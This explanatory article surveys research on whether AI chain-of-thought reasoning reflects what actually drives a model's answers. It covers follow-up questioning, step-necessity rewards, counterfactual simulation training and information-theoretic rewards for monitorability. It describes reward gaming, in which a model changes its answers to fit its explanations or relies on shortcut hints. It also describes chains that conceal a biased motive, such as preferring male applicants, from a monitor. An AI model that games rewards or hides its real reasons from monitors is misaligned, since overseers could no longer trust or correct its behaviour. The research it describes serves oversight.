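The simplest remedies don't require any training. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while the original chain was still in the input. Monitors did better when they could also read the chain the model wrote in response, especially if its first chain had been short. Asking repeatedly helped further. The gain was smaller when monitors saw only the model's reply and not the new chain.

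This is useful for investigating a suspicious answer, but the follow-up is a post-hoc explanation, so it can't have influenced that answer. The person asking also has to know what to ask about, since a question about a hint will not reveal a preference for male applicants.

Basu and Chakraborty had DeepSeek-V3.2 critique its own reasoning at an earlier stage, by telling it to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. On 100 film reviews, the model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer was almost the same, at 15.4% compared with 14.1% without the instruction.

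### Rewarding steps that matter

Basu and Chakraborty also tried to train for this directly by rewarding a small model when removing a step changed its answer. They report higher average rewards for their two versions of the method (−0.14 and −0.13) than for training on correctness alone (−0.34). But they describe this reward as a measure of task performance, and say they had yet to test whether the steps had become more necessary.

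Their own figures suggest that the steps had not. One version includes a safeguard meant to keep the answer dependent on the steps. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the answer's probabilities change when a step is removed, and intervenes if the divergence falls below −0.05. This divergence is never negative, so the safeguard could not have intervened. The measured divergence stayed at about 0.0000035, which means that removing a step had almost no effect on the answer.

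*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* also proposes extra rewards, one for reasoning that affects the answer and one for reasoning that can be verified. Such rewards can have side effects. In the experiments with images, the researchers gave credit only when the answer was correct and the chain supported it. Some training questions came with a correct caption or correct reasoning, and the model learned to rely on these because following them was the easiest way to get both the answer and the chain right.

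*Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares four changes to the training process on the arithmetic problems with hints. One of its measures is H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A once the chain C is known, which is close to zero if the chain contains everything needed to get the answer. One of the four changes, CoT Gradient, gave the clearest improvement both on this measure and on how much the answer depended on the chain, while the other three brought partial gains. Most of the methods still levelled off near 75% accuracy, so better faithfulness scores did not generally come with better arithmetic.

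### Rewarding predictions about the model's behaviour

Hase and Potts instead use a method they call counterfactual simulation training. A second model reads the chain and predicts how the first model will answer changed versions of the question. The first model's reward increases with the accuracy of these predictions. The reward is on the text, but a chain that merely looks good isn't enough, because the predictions have to match the first model's actual answers.

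A model can earn more of this reward, however, either by improving its explanations or by changing its answers to fit them. Take the model that answered that a spoon would sink because anything made of steel sinks, then correctly answered that a steel ship would float. It could improve its explanation by specifying that solid steel sinks. Or it could keep the explanation and start answering that steel ships sink, which would make it more predictable but less accurate. Rewarding correct answers as well as predictability should discourage the second option, at least on questions that have a correct answer.

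The method also depends on which changes the researchers make to the questions. If they never swap a male applicant for a female one, a model is not penalized for leaving gender out of its chains of thought.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The standard mathematical measure of this is conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question:

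I(A; C | x) = H(A | x) − H(A | x, C)

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, so the uncertainty about its answer is 1 bit. If a reader who has seen the chain of thought can assign 90% probability to one answer, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the chain has provided 0.53 bits of information.

Researchers can calculate this without labelling any behaviour as good or bad, which makes it attractive for training. It also penalises empty reasoning, since a row of dots that is the same every time provides no information. But if a model always gives the same answer to a question, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so every chain scores zero, even a completely faithful one. The measure is therefore of little use on easy questions, where models depend on their chains least.

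More importantly, a chain can predict the answer without showing the reason for it. A model that prefers male applicants might write that it will choose Mr Smith because of his experience, and then choose him. The chain would predict the decision perfectly and earn the full reward. A monitor looking for biased decisions needs information about what led to the choice, so training would have to include cases where the applicant's gender changes and the experience stays the same.
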